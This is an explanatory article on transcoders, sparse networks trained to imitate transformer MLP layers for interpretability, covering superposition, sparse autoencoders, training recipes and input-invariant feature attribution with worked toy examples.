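# Transcoders: sparse replacements for the MLP layers of transformers

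## MLP layers, features and sparse autoencoders

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates one component of a language model, the MLP layer, in a more readable form. It is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a trained network turns its input into its output. Much of that work is a search for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a date with a later year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuits programme to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues. MLP layers have been a persistent obstacle to finding circuits in language models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) took up an idea that others had proposed but hardly explored, and showed how transcoders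 might get around this obstacle. The method builds on an older tool, the sparse autoencoder.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then revises these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, the model turns each vector into a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the transcoder work, has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers.

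Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in:

x_mid = x_pre + Attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Just before the third MLP layer, for instance, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding, three attention outputs and two MLP outputs. Layers read from the stream by taking dot products with it, and a dot product with a sum splits into one piece per term, so it makes sense to ask how much each earlier layer contributed to what a later one picked up. (Most models also rescale the vector before a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that, apart from a varying scale factor,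 this step folds into the neighbouring weights.)

In its standard form the MLP layer is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

usually with a second bias added at the end. The matrix W_in has one row for each hidden unit, or neuron. The layer takes the dot product of x with that row, adds a bias, and passes the number through a fixed nonlinear function σ. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; GPT-2 small uses a smoother relative called GELU. What comes out is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a column in W_out, and the layer's output is the sum of all these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. So a neuron looks for one direction in the stream and writes another. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 3,072 in each layer of GPT-2 small.

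Many newer models, including Gemma 2, use a gated MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) found that this design predicts text better than an ungated MLP of equal size. Each gated neuron computes two dot products with the input x, called g and u, and its activation is σ(g) times u. This activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the neuron responds to a different input direction for each sign, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats each gated neuron as two units.

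MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues nevertheless dealt mainly with toy models that had no MLP layers, because the group had made little progress in understanding MLPs. They thought the clearest way forward would require "individually interpretable neurons", but they had found few.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

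The neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We learn very little about how the model processed a token from knowing that a polysemantic neuron fired on it.

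The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. If it is useful for a network to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, it can represent each property as a direction across many neurons instead of using a separate neuron for each. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one property slightly shifts the readings for others, an effect called interference.

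One example in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a small network to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

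The scheme is useful only if properties that are not neighbours rarely occur together. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one property is present with strength 1, each neighbour has a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets those false readings to zero and reduces the true one to a tolerable 0.69. If two properties that are not neighbours occur together, however, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent property between them has a reading of 0.62. The same ReLU then removes both real properties and leaves only the absent one.

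Toy models show that networks can use superposition, but they don't establish whether large language models do so on a large scale. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to the real case. It trained a layer of 1,024 densely active neurons to reproduce the outputs of an MLP layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons that had learned from ordinary text, and reached a normalised error of 0.078. A narrow, dense layer can therefore reproduce most of the output of a much wider, sparse one, as the hypothesis requires, though the experiment does not establish that ordinary training produces such compression. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

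Polysemantic neurons don't settle the question either, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the best possible loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the best loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction will favour the polysemantic neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: neurons also look polysemantic when feature directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

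The methods that follow depend less on which explanation is right than on whether a model's activations break up into a few interpretable directions at a time, which experiments can test.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to copy an activation vector x to its own output by way of a hidden layer that is very wide and almost entirely zero. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

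z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit of the SAE is a feature. Its row in W_enc is its encoder vector, the direction it detects, and its column in W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The number z_i is the feature's activation. The SAE's output is a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors, plus a constant. In a made-up example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break the model's activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

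Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. Those features, if they appear, come out of minimising a loss:

||x − SAE(x)||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, so activations of 3 and 1, with everything else at zero, add 4λ to the loss. Without this penalty, a wide SAE could copy its input perfectly with hundreds of features active at once, which would not make the input any easier to understand. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the copy less accurate.

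The goal is to keep the number of active features small, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Training penalizes the sum of the activations instead. This also penalizes strong activations, which pushes the SAE to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Later designs avoid this by separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used the JumpReLU design for more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models.

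Bricken and colleagues first demonstrated the method in detail on a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer had only 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. By that test, the typical feature was far easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

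Here, "feature" means a hidden unit of an SAE or a transcoder, though researchers also use the word for the properties the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the hidden units "latents", because a learned unit need not match anything the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A good score, even for interpretability, is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that an SAE has found the model's own units.

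### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means fewer features to interpret. If 40, 55 and 70 features are active on three tokens, the L0 over those tokens is 55.

Accuracy is harder to measure, and there are two common ways to express it. The first compares the vectors directly. If the true vector is (3, 4) and the SAE's copy is (3, 2), the squared error is 4. Whether that is large depends on how much the vectors vary, so researchers divide the average squared error by the average squared error from always guessing the mean vector. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 20 and the SAE gives 2, the FVU is 0.1.

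The other way is to measure how much the SAE's errors worsen the model's predictions. Researchers run the language model on a body of text and record its next-token loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They then substitute the SAE's output for the real activation and run the model again. If the loss rises from 3.50 to 3.56, the probability that the model typically gives the right token has fallen from about 3.0% to 2.8%. To judge whether an increase of 0.06 is large, Dunefsky and colleagues also measured the loss with the MLP layer's output fixed at its average. If that cruder replacement raises the loss by 0.30, the SAE's increase is a fifth as large.

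These measures can disagree. On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVUs for SAEs on MLP outputs and on the residual stream, but consistently larger loss increases for those on the stream. They conjecture that this is because any one MLP layer adds only a small part of what the stream carries. If a layer accounts for 1% of the stream's variance, an FVU of 0.1 on its output leaves an error equal to 0.1% of the stream's variance, while the same FVU on the stream itself leaves an error of 10%. Replacing a single MLP layer with a fairly poor copy may therefore raise the loss only slightly.

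### The computation an SAE leaves out

An SAE applied to the output of an MLP layer identifies the features that the layer writes into the residual stream for each token. It doesn't show how the layer computes those features, because the computation still runs through the layer's thousands of polysemantic neurons.

A second SAE on the layer's input gives readable features on both sides of the layer, but working out which input features produce which output features still requires tracing through the neurons in between. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is typically a dense combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Following a single link may therefore mean accounting for more neurons than anyone could examine.

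There are shortcuts that work on one prompt at a time, in which a researcher alters an input feature and observes the effect on an output feature. But the effect of changing an MLP layer's input depends on the rest of that input, so the result may not hold on other prompts. If a feature for Polish surnames matters for some output feature on one prompt, the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also have activated the output feature, or whether the output feature is inactive on other prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active. Averaging over many prompts shows a general tendency, but not how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

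Instead of tracing through the neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues explored replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input. This is harder than what an SAE does, because a transcoder has to reproduce a computation, while an SAE only has to reconstruct its input vector, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) observe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

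## What a transcoder is and how it is trained

### Definition and loss

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, and its equations look almost the same:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The input x is the vector that enters an MLP layer, and the transcoder's output TC(x) should be close to the vector that leaves it. Both vectors have d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream. For a transcoder with m features, the encoder matrix W_enc is m × d and the decoder matrix W_dec is d × m. The bias b_enc has m numbers, and b_dec has d. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used d = 768 and m = 24,576.

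The encoder and decoder vectors play the same roles as in an SAE. A negative encoder bias acts as a threshold that the dot product of x with the encoder vector must exceed for the feature to be active. If no feature is active on a token, the transcoder outputs only b_dec.

A transcoder is thus an MLP in its own right, with one hidden layer, just like the layer it replaces. Training minimises

||MLP(x) − TC(x)||² + λ||z||₁

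The first term is the squared distance between the real layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the SAE's sparsity penalty, unchanged.

To get training data, researchers run the language model on ordinary text and record the vectors that enter and leave the MLP layer for every token. They then train the transcoder on these vectors while the language model's weights stay frozen. The training text can run to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The loss does not include the language model's predictions. It penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction.

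Here is a toy case with d = 2 and three features. The encoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the encoder biases are −0.5, −1.5 and 0, and the input is x = (2, 1). Before the ReLU, the features have the values

2 − 0.5 = 1.5

1 − 1.5 = −0.5

−2 + 1 + 0 = −1

so z = (1.5, 0, 0), and only the first feature is active. If its decoder vector is (0, 2) and the decoder bias is zero, the output is 1.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 3), whatever the other two decoder vectors may be. Suppose the real MLP layer outputs (0.2, 2.8) for this input. Then the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With λ = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, for a total loss of 0.095.

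The penalty can be lowered without making the transcoder any sparser, by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its decoder vector to compensate. If we halve the first feature's encoder vector and bias and double its decoder vector, its activation falls to 0.75 and the output is still (0, 3), but the penalty is half as large. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero. One remedy is to fix the length of the decoder vectors. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, rescaled every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. In the toy case, that would make the decoder vector (0, 1), the encoder vector (2, 0) and the bias −1. The activation would then be 3, and rescaling could not reduce it.

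### How it differs from its relatives

If we replace MLP(x) with x in the loss, we get the loss of an SAE, so an SAE is a transcoder trained to imitate the identity function. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise treat SAEs and transcoders as one design with different inputs and outputs.

A transcoder differs from both an SAE on the MLP layer's input and an SAE on its output. In the toy case, the input SAE would receive (2, 1) and have to return (2, 1), while the output SAE would receive (0.2, 2.8) and have to return (0.2, 2.8). The transcoder receives (2, 1) and has to return (0.2, 2.8). Its first feature detects one direction, (1, 0), and writes a perpendicular one, (0, 2), which would be odd for an SAE feature but is normal for a step in a computation.

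The fairer SAE to compare with a transcoder depends on the question. When Dunefsky and colleagues asked whether people could interpret the features, they used an SAE on the layer's input. The encoder alone determines whether a feature is active on a piece of text, and this SAE's encoder reads the same kind of vector as the transcoder's. When they measured accuracy, they used an SAE on the layer's output, because its reconstruction and the transcoder's output can both replace the same vector in the language model.

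A third related method needs no new network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps the original MLP layer but, on each token, sets all except its strongest neuron activations to zero; keeping about 50 works well. The paper treats the result as a narrow transcoder because it has an encoder, a sparse hidden layer and a decoder. However, its units are the model's existing neurons, so it can't have more units than the layer has neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layer had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output, although a trained linear map applied to the pruned output repaired much of the damage to the model's predictions.

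A transcoder has more features than the MLP layer it replaces has neurons. In GPT-2 small, it has 24,576 features in place of 3,072 neurons, eight times as many, and training can point them in any direction. This freedom is the reason for using a transcoder, but it also means that a transcoder whose outputs closely match the MLP's may still compute them in a different way.

### Where the idea came from

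Several people had roughly the same idea before anyone developed it far. Marks (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released a collection of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, along with training code written with Aaron Mueller. The code included an experimental option called the "MLP stretcher", which predicted an MLP layer's output from the layer's input through a sparse hidden layer. Marks credits Max Li with suggesting it. The reasoning was that features may be the neurons that a sufficiently large model would have, so it makes sense to train a larger version of the layer and look at its neurons. The results seemed decent, but Marks and Mueller did not take the idea further.

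In *Sparse MLP Distillation*, Slava Chalnev worried that an SAE trained on an MLP's hidden activations may learn patterns unrelated to what the layer computes. Features that a second network needs to reproduce the layer's output should be more relevant. Chalnev assumed that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour probably use the same features, which is a substantial assumption. Chalnev then trained a sparse ReLU network, four times as wide as the original MLP, to copy an MLP layer in a two-layer model trained on short stories.

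The copy's reconstruction error was about three times that of an SAE with the same number of features (3.30 against 1.08), and Chalnev concluded that the SAE was the better tool. A reader who had trained similar networks on another small story model disagreed and suggested that the sparsity penalty had been too weak. With a stronger penalty, that reader's sparse layers recovered between 81% and 96% of the loss added by setting the layer's output to zero.

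Chalnev also raised a problem that better tuning can't fix. A model may build up one feature over several consecutive MLP layers, and a transcoder that imitates a single layer will capture only part of it. An SAE on the residual stream could find the feature once it is complete. Later researchers responded with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. According to Zhuo and colleagues, this lets a single feature capture a computation that the model spreads over many layers.

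The idea appeared again in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a collection of informal research notes. Adly Templeton and three colleagues proposed training a sparse network to predict a model's activations at one point from its activations at an earlier point. They tried this across the nonlinearity inside an MLP layer, across a whole MLP layer (a transcoder), and across an attention layer. Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, though the group couldn't yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's.

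They did see one clear advantage, which is that the encoder of such a network reads directly from the residual stream and the decoder writes directly to it, with only one simple nonlinearity in between. This would make it much easier to follow connections from one layer to the next and to extend the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues to models with MLP layers.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda followed this up with first results in April 2024 and a full paper in June. They trained transcoders on three language models, compared them with SAEs, and worked out the circuit analysis method that Anthropic had only suggested in its note.

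### Inputs and starting weights

A transcoder is very similar to an SAE, but some details of SAE training code stop making sense if only the target is changed.

Language models rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the rescaled vector, which is the MLP's input. If the stream vector doubles in length without changing direction, the rescaling cancels the doubling, so the MLP's output stays the same. If a transcoder took the raw stream as input instead, every dot product would double, and the transcoder would have to learn to undo this as well as imitate the MLP.

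Gemma 2 rescales the vector by dividing it by its root mean square, then multiplying each coordinate by a learned number. Lieberum and colleagues merged the learned numbers into the MLP's input weights, so that their transcoders received vectors of equal length, √d. They then divided both inputs and targets by √d. A common scale matters because raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude from layer to layer. If the activations are ten times larger, squared errors are a hundred times larger, while the sparsity penalty grows more slowly or not at all. A value of λ that works well in one layer would therefore be far too weak in a layer with much larger activations.

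Even after scaling, the first token of a text often has an activation vector much longer than usual. A vector 20 times the usual length can contribute 400 times the usual squared error, so a few such tokens could dominate the loss. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation is more than 20 times the average length in any layer, and almost all of those are first tokens. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained transcoders on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to detect faulty reasoning steps. They removed the special token that marks the start of a text because they found it made training unstable.

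Lieberum and colleagues dropped two SAE habits for their transcoders. Many SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the input before encoding it:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Subtracting the decoder bias, b_dec, from the input is reasonable in an SAE because the bias is a baseline for the vectors that the SAE reconstructs, and the encoder then handles only departures from that baseline. In a transcoder, b_dec is a baseline for the MLP's *outputs*, so subtracting it from the input would only shift the input by an unrelated vector. The transcoders therefore add b_dec at the end and subtract nothing at the start.

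SAE training also often starts with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially writes back the same direction it detects. This is a good first guess for an SAE, which has to copy its input, but not for a transcoder, whose features detect directions in the MLP's input and write directions in the MLP's output. Lieberum and colleagues therefore initialized the two matrices independently.

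Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, instead started with every decoder vector at zero and the decoder bias at the average output of the MLP layer. Before training, their transcoder therefore gives the same output for every token and has an FVU of 1. Features can also start at the directions of the MLP's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the choice of starting weights affects how many features in early layers end up matching neurons.

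Paulo and colleagues also changed the architecture. Suppose that 32 features are active, and that x changes a little without turning any feature on or off. The transcoder's output can then move only within the space spanned by those 32 decoder vectors. An MLP layer is less restricted, because many more of its neurons are active at once. The skip transcoder makes up for this with an extra matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

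f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

W_skip is the same for every token and models the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the features can model the rest. But some of the computation now runs through a dense matrix instead of through features, and Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that matrix to future work.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

As in an SAE, the L1 penalty pushes activations below the values that would give the most accurate output. In the toy case, the first feature's activation would ideally be 1.4, which gives 2.8 in the second coordinate. With λ = 0.01, the activation that minimizes the loss is about 1.399. Raising λ to 1 to get a sparser transcoder lowers that activation to 1.275 and the output to 2.55.

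TopK and JumpReLU avoid this in different ways. Suppose three features have the values 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2 before the activation function. A ReLU keeps all three. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3.0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 on each feature keeps the 3.0 and the 0.9, both at full strength. If the values on the next token are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, TopK still keeps one feature, while JumpReLU keeps none. JumpReLU can use more features on a complicated token and fewer on a simple one, which is one reason Lieberum and colleagues preferred it.

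JumpReLU is harder to train. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active features directly, but moving a threshold slightly doesn't change this number unless an activation lies right at the threshold. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training uses an approximate gradient computed from activations within a narrow band around each threshold. If the band is too wide, the gradient estimates are biased and accuracy suffers, but if it is too narrow, they are so noisy that the thresholds don't train and the result isn't sparse.

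TopK lets researchers choose the number of active features in advance. With either kind of penalty, they have to guess λ, train, check the resulting L0, and often start again. Paulo and colleagues adopted TopK for this reason.

The most direct comparison of TopK and JumpReLU comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their simplest TopK version kept 10 features in each layer, or 360 per token, and reached an FVU of 27.6%. JumpReLU used more features, 452 per token, but had a worse FVU of 32.2%. The penalty in the JumpReLU run was meant to bring the number of features to a target, but it weakened as the number approached the target, so the transcoder never reached it.

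Using the same number of active features in every layer has a drawback, because some layers are much harder to approximate than others. With 10 features per layer, the FVU was between about 5% and 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues' method keeps the total at 360 features but selects them from all layers together. Layer 16 then had about 14 active features per token on average, and the last layer had fewer than one. The overall FVU fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%.

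This is good evidence that TopK is easier to get right, but not that it is always better. Zhuo and colleagues were testing their own TopK method, and they report that JumpReLU was sensitive to the size of the penalty, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. Cross-layer transcoders also train all layers jointly, which makes sparsity harder to control than in a single-layer transcoder. Earlier work on SAEs found JumpReLU slightly better.

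All three functions keep activations at zero or above, though a transcoder does not strictly need this. GPT-2 small's MLP layers use GELU, which dips below zero, and a transcoder imitating them could use it too. Chalnev tried this and found that 70% of the features became near copies of the original neurons, compared with 29% under ReLU. The remaining features in the GELU transcoder were almost never active. Activations that can be slightly negative are also harder to interpret, whereas with ReLU a higher number means more of the feature.

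### Dead features

Some features end up inactive on every token. The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative values, so a feature receives no gradient from the main loss on tokens where it is inactive. If it is inactive on every token, that loss never updates its weights, and the feature wastes memory and computation. In the toy case, this happens to the second feature if the second coordinate of x never exceeds 1.5 in the training text.

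More features die when the hidden layer is wide and the penalty is strong. In Marks's release, SAEs with 8,192 features kept at least 59% of them alive in every layer, while those with 32,768 features and a penalty three times as strong kept between 12% and 23%. The activation function matters too. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of the features were dead under JumpReLU and only 3% under TopK, even though both runs had an extra loss term to prevent this. The JumpReLU run therefore had many fewer working features than its nominal size suggests, which probably explains part of its higher error.

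An early remedy was to give dead features new weights periodically during training. Anthropic reported that more than half of the features in very large SAEs could still be dead, and proposed a method called "ghost grads". It runs the dead features a second time with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential is always positive and always has a slope, so every dead feature gets a gradient. The loss then compares their combined output with whatever the live features failed to reconstruct, which pushes the dead features to learn it. This left very few dead features, often none, but roughly doubled the compute needed for training, and Anthropic later changed its view of the method.

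### A recipe from 2024 and one from 2026

Dunefsky and colleagues trained with the plain loss, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, without any of these remedies. They chose the learning rate and λ largely by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues later worked on a much larger model, using methods that had become common by then.

| | 2024 recipe (Dunefsky) | 2026 recipe (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
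| Features per layer | 32 × model width (24,576 in GPT-2 small) | 131,072, also 32 × model width |
| Sparsity | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK, 128 active features |
| Training text | 60 million tokens | 10 billion tokens, four passes |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dead features | no remedy | extra loss for features inactive over 10 million tokens |
| Hardware | one A100 GPU | 32 H200 GPUs |

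The 2026 recipe uses the same relative width as the 2024 recipe but more than 160 times as much text. With the 2024 recipe, training one transcoder took about half an hour for GPT-2 small and about three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B. Some of the extra text in the 2026 recipe may have been unnecessary, since Zhao and colleagues found that the loss had mostly stopped falling after about 4,000 training steps.

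Transcoders are large compared with the models they are used to explain, even with the low-compute recipe. The two matrices of a GPT-2 small transcoder hold 2 × 768 × 24,576 weights, or about 38 million, while the MLP layer has 4.7 million. A full set for all 12 layers has about 450 million weights, nearly four times as many as the whole of GPT-2 small. The replacement is simpler than the original only in that just a few of its weights matter on any one token.

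The two recipes differ in so many ways that comparing their results wouldn't show which change mattered, which makes it hard to generalise from any single set of transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues found transcoders less accurate than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the reverse of the result on GPT-2 small, but could not tell whether the cause was the newer model or the training method. Their list of possible explanations included the 2024 recipe's low learning rate and its lack of any protection against dead features.

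Zhao and colleagues separately tested the effect of the training text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a chat model, but their transcoders had learned from general web text, so they made a second version by training them further, for one pass over a million real conversations with chatbots. The transcoders were meant to help a classifier spot mistakes in the model's reasoning. After the extra training, the classifier did better on some measures and worse on others.

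## Weights that hold for every input and activations that depend on the prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly to find feature connections that stay the same from one prompt to the next. SAEs on either side of an MLP layer can't supply such connections.

### Why SAE features lack fixed connections through an MLP layer

Suppose an SAE on an MLP layer's input has two features with activations x₁ and x₂, and an SAE on the output has a feature with activation y. Suppose also that the neurons in between compute

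y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A natural measure of the connection from the first feature to y is the slope, which is how much y rises per unit increase in x₁. At (2, 1) both terms are positive and grow with x₁, so the slope is 2. At (0.5, 1) the second term stays at zero, so the slope is 1. At (0.2, 0.5) both terms stay at zero, so the slope is 0. The connection has no single strength because the slope depends on which neurons are active, which depends on the whole input.

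Input-times-gradient, a standard attribution method, multiplies this slope by the feature's current activation. It gives 2 × 2 = 4 at (2, 1) and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at (0.5, 1), with both factors differing between the two inputs. It can also misstate the effect of removing the feature. Setting x₁ to zero at (2, 1) lowers y by 3, not 4. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons rather than two, so its slopes can vary in far more complicated ways.

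Let x₁ be the Polish-surname feature from the earlier example by Dunefsky and colleagues, and let x₂ be a feature for English surnames. At (2, 1) the slope of y in x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the English-surname feature seems irrelevant on that prompt. But at (0, 2) it activates y by itself, and at (0.2, 0.5) the Polish-surname feature is active while y is zero. Neither fact follows from the slopes at (2, 1).

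This argument shows that slopes can vary, but some may vary little. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-70M, a linear model is good enough for a large fraction of the features computed across an MLP layer. A single average slope would describe those features fairly well, though a researcher would first have to identify them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains the input and output SAEs together, with a penalty on the slopes between them, so that each input feature affects only a few output features. That leaves fewer connections to study, but their strengths can still change with the input.

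### How the attribution splits in two

With transcoders, the derivation takes only a few lines. Take feature i in one layer's transcoder and feature i' in a later layer's, both on the same token. Before its ReLU, the later feature has the value

f_enc,i' · x' + b'

where f_enc,i' is its encoder vector, b' is its bias and x' is the vector entering its MLP layer. If we leave out the rescaling step for now, x' is the residual stream, and the earlier MLP layer's output is one term in that sum. Its piece of the dot product is f_enc,i' · MLP(x).

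If the earlier transcoder is accurate, we can put its output in place of MLP(x). That output is also a sum, with one term z_j(x) f_dec,j for each feature j, plus a constant bias. Splitting the dot product a second time gives each feature its own piece, and the piece for feature i is

attribution = z_i(x) · (f_dec,i · f_enc,i')

The first factor is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is the input-invariant weight, which depends only on two vectors that are fixed after training. We can therefore compute it without running the model on any text.

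In the toy transcoder from the previous section, the first feature has encoder vector (1, 0), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (0, 2). Suppose a feature in a later layer has encoder vector (0.5, 1). The weight between them is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2 on every input. At x = (2, 1) the first feature's activation is 1.5 and it contributes 3. At x = (1, 1) its activation is 0.5 and it contributes 1. At x = (0.4, 1) it is inactive and contributes nothing.

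This is still input-times-gradient, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, but the gradient is now constant. The MLP layer's nonlinearity is now inside z_i(x), which is computed with one dot product, one bias and one ReLU. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used SAEs and transcoders together on GPT-2 small for a similar purpose. They stress that this removes the need for a linear approximation when computing each unit's contribution.

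The decoder vectors of an SAE on the MLP layer's output also have fixed dot products with later encoder vectors, but tracing an SAE feature back one more step means going through the MLP's neurons. With a transcoder feature, we can apply the same formula to each earlier layer, back to the first.

The fixed weights also show connections that a single prompt can miss. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose two strongest connections from the first layer's transcoder were from a feature for Eastern European surnames and a feature for English surnames. A prompt containing only a Polish name would have revealed just one of them.

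The size of a weight, however, depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The rescaled version of the first toy feature, with decoder vector (0, 1), has a weight of 1 instead of 2, but it still contributes 3 at (2, 1). Raw weights are therefore only comparable if the decoder vectors have a common scale. Even then, a feature with a small weight may contribute more because it is usually more active.

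The formula also covers only direct effects. If feature A has a weight of 2 to feature B, and B has a weight of 3 to feature C, then each unit of A's activation adds 6 to C through B while B is active, and nothing while B is inactive. Indirect effects therefore depend on the prompt even though the weights are fixed.

### Following a feature through an attention head

So far both features have been on the same token. Information moves between tokens only through attention layers, each of which consists of several heads working side by side (12 in GPT-2 small). To update token t, a head assigns a score to t and to every earlier token, and these scores add up to 1. It multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a fixed matrix called W_OV and adds up the results in proportion to the scores. Token s thus adds

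score(t, s) · W_OV x_s

to the stream at token t. Its contribution to a later feature on token t is the dot product of this vector with the feature's encoder vector, which we can rearrange as

score(t, s) · (W_OVᵀ f_enc,i') · x_s

The vector W_OVᵀ f_enc,i' acts as an encoder vector for the source token. It is the direction that will activate the later feature if the head attends to that token. Since x_s is itself a sum that includes the outputs of earlier transcoders, feature i on token s has the attribution

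z_i · score(t, s) · (f_dec,i · W_OVᵀ f_enc,i')

Two factors now depend on the prompt, the earlier feature's activation and the head's score, while the dot product of the weights does not. Suppose that in the toy example W_OV swaps the two coordinates. Then W_OVᵀ turns the later encoder vector (0.5, 1) into (1, 0.5), and its dot product with the decoder vector (0, 2) is 1. If the earlier feature has activation 1.5 and the head's score is 0.6, the contribution is 0.9. With a score of 0.1, it would be 0.15.

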